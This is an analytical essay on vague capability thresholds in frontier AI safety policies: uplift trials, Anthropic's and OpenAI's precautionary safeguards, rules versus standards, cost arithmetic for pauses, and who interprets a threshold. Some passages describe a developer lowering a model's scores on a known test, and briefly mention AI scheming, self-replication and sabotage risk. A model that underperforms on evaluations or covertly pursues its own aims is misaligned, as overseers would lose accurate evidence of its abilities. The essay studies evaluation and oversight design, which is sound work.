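Model A looks slightly more dangerous on the average, but if a weapon requires every stage, model B is nearly three times as dangerous. Which figure to use depends on how the stages combine in the real activity, so better data on the three stages would not settle it. Anyone who writes a test and a score into a policy chooses a row of this table, perhaps without realizing it.

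Jo and Wilson applied four of these theories to the same benchmark results and found that the interpretation changed systematically with the theory. They propose an "evaluation card" on which evaluators record their modelling assumptions and the reasons for them, and they don't claim that any one theory is best. Their experiments tested models answering questions, not people working with models, so their argument applies to uplift trials only by analogy. The analogy seems sound, and if anything the problem is worse in a trial, because the theory must also account for what the person contributes.

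An explicit theory also helps testers recognize when a definition is out of date. Suppose the author chose Task T because they believed hands-on technique was the main obstacle for novices. If cheap automated laboratories later do that work for novices, the theory no longer holds and the task needs replacing. Without a recorded reason for the choice, testers could keep measuring uplift on Task T accurately for years after the task stopped mattering.

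### Why Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance

Anthropic's tests were more exact at first than they are now. Its first policy, from September 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance, subject to board approval. The policy also gave figures for the testing method, such as a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level, and 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities.

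In October 2024 Anthropic abandoned this approach. The new policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. According to the changelog, predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". The company's most accurate tests were also changing too often for board approval to be practical. Anthropic replaced the figures with more general requirements because, it said, new research can make specific methods outdated and the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

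A test that misses some risks and exaggerates others correlates poorly with what it is meant to indicate. Anthropic was therefore describing a failure of construct validity, which more precise wording would not have fixed. For example, the first policy had called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, at a fairly modest level of ability. By the time of the same revision, in October 2024, the company no longer believed that such abilities required those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation.

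This is limited evidence against preset tests in general, because the reasons come from the company that gained the flexibility, and the changelog includes no example of a test that missed a real danger. A critic could reply that any trigger will look too conservative to a developer whose models are getting close to it. Still, the complaint about outdated tests is plausible, because models have quickly reached the maximum score on many benchmarks.

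Anthropic's 2026 revisions added detail to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research but left the choice of tests open. This is reasonable in principle, because outsiders can tell what the company is trying to measure and testers can adopt better tests as they appear. It works less well when the quantity is hard to observe, such as whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, because outsiders then have to judge both the evidence and the choice of evidence. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge developers' arguments about risk.

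### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide between a rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h", and a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes the two by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, whereas a court does it for a standard afterwards.

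Rules usually cost more to write, according to Kaplow, while standards cost more to apply, because everyone affected has to work out what they require and a court then has to do so again. It follows that a rule pays off if people use it often enough before it goes out of date. Suppose that writing an exact test takes 50 days of expert work and applying it takes 5 days per model, while judging a model against an open phrase takes 20 days and the phrase costs almost nothing to write. If the test stays useful for *k* models, its cost per model is

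50/*k* + 5 days

This is less than 20 days if *k* is greater than 3.3, so the test saves time only if it lasts for at least four models. If evaluators have to replace it every two models, as they might when tests change as often as Anthropic reports, the open phrase takes less time.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can easily find out beforehand what the rule requires. A developer who knows that 10 points on Task T will trigger stricter security can start building that security a year ahead, but if the trigger is "significant" help, the developer may wait to see how that word is interpreted.

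Precision also makes comparison possible. If two companies report uplift on the same task against the same baseline, a regulator can rank their models, but it can learn very little from two verdicts of "not significant". Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes current AI evaluation as largely a collection of results that nobody can compare, and argues that what counts as a capability depends on the operations and scales chosen to measure it. The formal theory of AI measurement that Perrier proposes is still an outline, but companies can agree on one task without a complete theory.

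Accountability is also a reason to define thresholds more exactly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safeguards may become more ad hoc. This matters more for AI policies than for most laws, where an independent judge makes standards tolerable. When a driver and the police disagree about a reasonable speed, a court with no stake in the answer decides. When a company interprets its own standard, as Anthropic does, there is no such judge.

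Exact rules catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Under the illustrative definition, a model that gives no help with Task T but a great deal with a different route to a weapon stays below the threshold. Kaplow treats this as a problem of how detailed the law is, which is separate from the choice between rules and standards, a matter of when the law's content is set. A rule with ten tasks covers more routes than a rule with one, and a court can apply a standard crudely. An open phrase should therefore be compared with the best rule its author could practically write, which may be long, though even a long list of tasks will omit threats that nobody has thought of yet.

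Rules can also be gamed. A developer could try to avoid stricter safeguards by making its model score lower. If the developer knows what Task T is, it could remove the relevant knowledge from the model, so that measured uplift falls from 12 points to 4 while uplift at similar tasks stays at 12. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluations secure and maintaining them over time. They add that, ideally, developers should not know exactly which evaluations an outside auditor runs.

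As a compromise between precision and secrecy, the policy could define meaningful uplift as the average over a large sealed set of tasks, publish the rules for choosing the tasks, and let an outside body draw a few at random. The definition would remain exact, just as "mean diameter" was exact for the shaft, but the draw would add sampling error. For instance, if uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, drawing five tasks leaves an uncertainty of 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 points in the average, in addition to the error from the limited number of participants. The main drawback is that the public could no longer inspect the tasks and would have to trust the body that keeps them.

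### Earlier and easier warning levels

Authors can also try to base a threshold on something simpler that happens sooner. Thresholds already differ in how easy they are to measure and how close they are to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum places computing power used in training at one end, since it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It becomes a poorer guide as better algorithms achieve more with less computing power. The estimated probability and size of the harm are at the other end. They are what people care about, but they are very hard to estimate for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum recommends using computing power at most as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

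Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can have the dangerous capability. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these skills for each danger, and companies would commit to safeguards for particular items on it. A small skill is easier to define and test than "meaningful" help with a weapon, so outsiders could more easily check whether a model has it.

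Testing for a necessary skill works like a screening test. If the skill really is necessary, a model that lacks it cannot be dangerous in that way, but a model that has it may be harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have the dangerous capability, and that all 10 have the necessary skill, as do 50 of the others. The test flags every dangerous model, but only 10 of the 60 models it flags, or 17%, are dangerous. Applying full safeguards to every flagged model would be expensive. A cheaper response, such as more testing and early work on safeguards, makes better sense, and this is roughly what Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomous abilities required.

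This approach depends mostly on the skills being necessary, and they are more clearly necessary for some dangers than for others. Pistillo's example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims and has to supply every skill itself. An uplift threshold concerns a person using the model, who can supply the skills it lacks. A model that is very bad at interpreting photographs of failed experiments may still give enough help to someone who can interpret them, so its lack of that skill does much less to rule out the danger.

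Pistillo considers several objections to listing the precursors. Researchers may understand AI capabilities too poorly to list them, experts may disagree about which ones matter, and an international standard typically takes about three years, by which time the list could be obsolete. It might also be easier to agree on what "meaningfully improved assistance" means. Pistillo replies that industry could begin with whatever experts already agree on, through a quicker body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. This answers the worry about delay but is less convincing about disagreement, because the precursors that experts dispute could be the important ones.

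Warning signs can also come from events outside testing. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls learning one night in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The team had agreed beforehand that sustained transmission between people would trigger an emergency response. Data from nearby hospitals showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

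For AI, Panjabi proposes watching for three signs: a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, an order for a dangerous AI-generated DNA sequence, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The DNA order comes closest to the British standard because it either happens or it doesn't, though observers need a way to trace the sequence to an AI system. "Advanced" and "substantially" would need their own definitions. All three signs could also appear only after a model is in use, too late for a company deciding whether to release it.

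The best argument for intermediate levels is that partial evidence can trigger them. If a threshold covers the whole path to a weapon, anyone can deny that a model has crossed it by naming one step that nobody has tested, and for legal and ethical reasons there will always be one. Intermediate levels also lower the stakes of each dispute, because safeguards increase by less at a time.

But the boundary of each new level can be as vague as the one above it. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. Within a year the company was struggling to rule out even the lower one, AI R&D-4, and the current policy no longer includes it. Anthropic notes in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but does not define any.

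## How should decisions be made while a threshold stays vague?

A company cannot put off every release until people agree on what its thresholds mean. Anthropic and OpenAI have often used precautionary activation, switching on the safeguards for a threshold without deciding whether the model has crossed it.

### "Treating" a model as dangerous

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters on users' requests and the model's answers. These safeguards were meant for models past the company's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was past it. In February 2026 Anthropic explained such decisions by saying that its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low.

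OpenAI also chose to apply safeguards despite uncertainty when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated July 17, 2025, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give the meaningful help the High threshold describes.

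The system cards of 2026 word these decisions differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company is "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. Readers can tell from "treating" that the safeguards are on, but not whether OpenAI thinks the models have crossed the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on an Anthropic model from September, uses the same verb for Anthropic's position on non-novel weapons.

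By November, OpenAI had adopted firmer wording, stating that both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The change doesn't necessarily reflect a jump in ability. Mowshowitz notes slightly lower scores on the tests for that level, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology relative to earlier models, with no distinct step up. OpenAI may have gathered more evidence or simply changed its wording.

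A cybersecurity case was resolved faster. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. Since this took less than four weeks, the doubt was probably about evidence. In biology, Anthropic still had no clear verdict nine months after activating its safeguards. "Cannot rule out" describes both cases, but OpenAI needed more tests, while Anthropic may also have needed a better definition.

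### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had planned to respond to a model reaching a threshold by applying its own safeguards, showing its evidence to governments and other developers, and urging them to act as well. In the February 2026 review, Anthropic concluded that this effort to persuade others had mostly failed. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and could not tell whether some models that were clearly close to a threshold had passed it.

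Biology is Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity". The easy tests no longer showed the risk was low, but they did not show it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. The company could act on its own doubts, but those doubts were "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry.

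Anthropic attributes the problem to an immature science of evaluation, but that explains only part of it. A faster trial would have solved the problem of outdated models. People could still have disagreed about whether a model helps "significantly" if novices work faster with it but no more of them finish. To persuade a government on that point, Anthropic would have needed to agree with that government beforehand on what "significantly" means.

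Activating safeguards as a precaution may prolong the ambiguity. A company that has already paid for filters has little reason to run an expensive trial to find out whether it needed them. The question can then stay open until a much costlier safeguard depends on the answer.

### From fixed levels to written arguments

Anthropic's earlier policies attached a list of required controls to each safety level, but described only levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. By 2026 the company doubted that it could meet the higher levels on its own. For example, the research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine their purpose.

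Anthropic chose to rely on written arguments about risk. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not lead to a particular kind of catastrophe. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

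A written argument can work better than a checklist when a threshold is vague, because it can cover several readings of the threshold at once. It can also make it less important to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for entry-level research, Anthropic would have had to write a case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

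The vagueness remains, however, because somebody has to decide which arguments are "strong", and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about that. With a checklist, outsiders could at least see whether a control was missing.

### What a mistake costs

The more a safeguard costs, the higher the chance of harm needed to justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model might lead to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and that filters costing $50 million would prevent it. The filters are worth their cost if the chance of the attack is above $50 million/$10 billion, or 0.5%. If the only effective safeguard is a pause that costs $3 billion, the chance has to be above 30%. If the chance is 5%, a company should install the filters but not pause.

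A pause by one company may also prevent less harm than the calculation assumes. If rivals offer similar models, pausing might reduce the chance of an attack only from 5% to 4%, which would avoid $100 million in expected harm. Anthropic argues similarly in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

The probability in these calculations is the chance of an attack, so nobody has to decide what "significantly" means. But a company bears the full losses from its own pause and only part of the damage from an attack, so it has a reason to underestimate that chance. Companies commit to thresholds in advance partly so that they cannot redo the calculation before each release. The commitment works only if there is some way to apply the threshold's wording.

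### Acting if any reading is met

A cautious company could add safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold on any admissible reading. Its mistakes would typically be false alarms. For example, if "significant" can mean a doubling, a model that raises novices' success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would trigger the safeguards.

Much of the burden of strict safeguards falls on legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If users' requests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 earlier blocks stopped requests that Anthropic now allows. The company could correct this without settling whether the model had crossed a threshold. It also limits the burden by releasing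 one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos.

A precaution also has to run on all the traffic it is meant to cover. The Next Web reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Mowshowitz says the gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

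This approach gives developers a reason to write precise thresholds, since each reading they exclude removes a possible trigger. They may be tempted to exclude the readings their next model would meet, even if those are the most sensible, while opponents of a release may be tempted to propose far-fetched ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity partly avoids these problems by listing the alternatives. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" still need interpreting, but critics cannot add a third condition after the tests.

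When safeguards are easy to apply, it seems right to act if any reading of the threshold suggests it has been crossed. This works badly when the safeguard is a long pause, because a single doubtful reading could stop a company for months, and the company would probably rewrite the threshold first. A limited pause is easier to accept. For example, OpenAI stopped only the work with Astra that lacked the new controls, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that this work could resume once it complied.

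### Acting only if every reading is met

A company could instead wait to apply safeguards until a model crosses the threshold on every admissible reading. It would then typically err by missing a danger. Suppose the readings are a doubling of novices' success rate and a rise of 10 percentage points. A model that raises the rate from 4% to 13% would not trigger safeguards, because the rise is only 9 points, even though more than three times as many novices succeed. Developers also gain from leaving the wording vague, because one demanding reading is enough to block the safeguards.

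Waiting until a model meets every reading of a threshold makes little sense for cheap safeguards, since waiting saves little money and could allow a catastrophe. The case for waiting is stronger when the safeguard is a pause, because a verdict that holds on every reading is hard to dispute. Anthropic lacked that kind of evidence when it wanted others to act. However, by the time a model meets the most demanding reading, it may have been dangerous for some time.

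Anthropic treats doubt differently depending on how burdensome the precaution is. It activated filters because it could not show that the risk was low. Its commitments to delay development apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. They also require either "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

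The cost calculation supports some difference of this kind, but it does not support always demanding near-certainty before a pause, because the required probability also depends on the size of the harm. If the possible damage is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a $3 billion pause that would prevent it is worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeds 3%.

### Who should interpret the threshold?

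The other option is to give a named person or body the power to decide what the threshold means. This always produces a verdict, whereas a list of readings may not. But one mistaken interpretation can affect many decisions, and anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to lobby the interpreter. Policy authors may also write less carefully if they expect someone else to fill the gaps. A company can adopt cheap safeguards first and ask for an interpretation later, but it will want a ruling before an expensive pause, and whether it complies will depend on the interpreter's authority.

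At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and can see all the evidence and decide quickly. However, the officer also proposes changes to the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may release. Anthropic publishes every change to the policy's text, but the policy does not require it to publish the officer's interpretations.

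Anthropic has some internal checks. Staff can report violations anonymously. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

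Insiders' flexibility in applying a threshold can increase safety as well as reduce it. Mowshowitz predicted that companies would find ways around inconvenient thresholds, but also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't.

Outside reviewers are more independent but have less power. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. It found that an early version, without the model's separate filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio achieved this change in under three weeks without any formal authority, but the change concerned a safeguard and didn't require anyone to interpret a threshold.

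The review of Claude Mythos 5.1 concerned the threshold for novel weapons. Based on the public evidence, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed it. They objected that the determination relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had similarly noted that Anthropic based an earlier determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

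Outside reviewers can also change a threshold's meaning without noticing. The Mythos reviewers describe the question in one place as whether the model could replace specialised expertise, which is close to Anthropic's wording, and in another as whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. A model that doubled specialists' speed but could not do their work would fit only the second description.

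Anthropic's policy requires that formal external reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that the Trust approve their selection. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but they cannot overrule Anthropic, and the topics the policy assigns them do not specifically include what a threshold means. The Trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

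A regulator could apply one reading of the threshold to every company. It could also order them all to pause, so that none would have to worry about rivals continuing. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' arguments eventually, and recommends that countries harmonise their standards. But regulators can be slow, they may lack access or expertise, and a mistaken reading would affect the whole industry.

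Governments can also influence a release without interpreting a vague threshold. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. Such a request can delay wider access, but it gives other companies no interpretation to follow.

These strengths suggest dividing the work. The company's officer should activate easily adopted safeguards without waiting for anyone else, and outside reviewers should check whether the officer's conclusion holds under other interpretations of the threshold. Where a threshold could require a long pause, a regulator should make the final interpretation, because the company has too much at stake and the reviewers have no power to bind its rivals.

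### What a determination should disclose

Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain why. The policy does not explicitly require the company to name which readings of a threshold it considered. In each determination, the company should state which reading it used, which it rejected and why, and whether any rejected reading would change the verdict.

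Suppose a trial finds that 4% of novices complete a laboratory task with the web alone, 9% with last year's model and 10% with the new one, and that those with the new model finish a day sooner than those with the web alone. Assume the trial is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The disclosure could look like this:

| Reading of "significantly help" | Decision and reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
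| At least doubles the success rate compared with the web | Used, because the safeguard is cheap and this is the more cautious of the two readings left | Crossed |
| Adds at least 10 points compared with the web | Admissible but not used | Not crossed |
| At least doubles the success rate compared with last year's model | Rejected, because risk could rise steadily without a crossing | Not crossed |
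| Saves any time at all | Rejected, because it counts trivial help | Crossed |

A reader who disagrees with the company's choice can find their preferred reading in the table and see the verdict under it. The company should list the readings before it sees the results and let outsiders suggest additions, so that it cannot omit an inconvenient one.

The need for secrecy is seldom a good reason for a company to withhold its baseline or the size of effect it counts as significant. Anthropic allows redactions to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy. These concerns apply mostly to the evidence, such as training methods or details of dangerous experiments, and disclosing the baseline or effect size reveals little of that kind.

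A company that takes precautionary measures should also say whether a larger trial or a settled definition would end them, so that a government knows which to help with.
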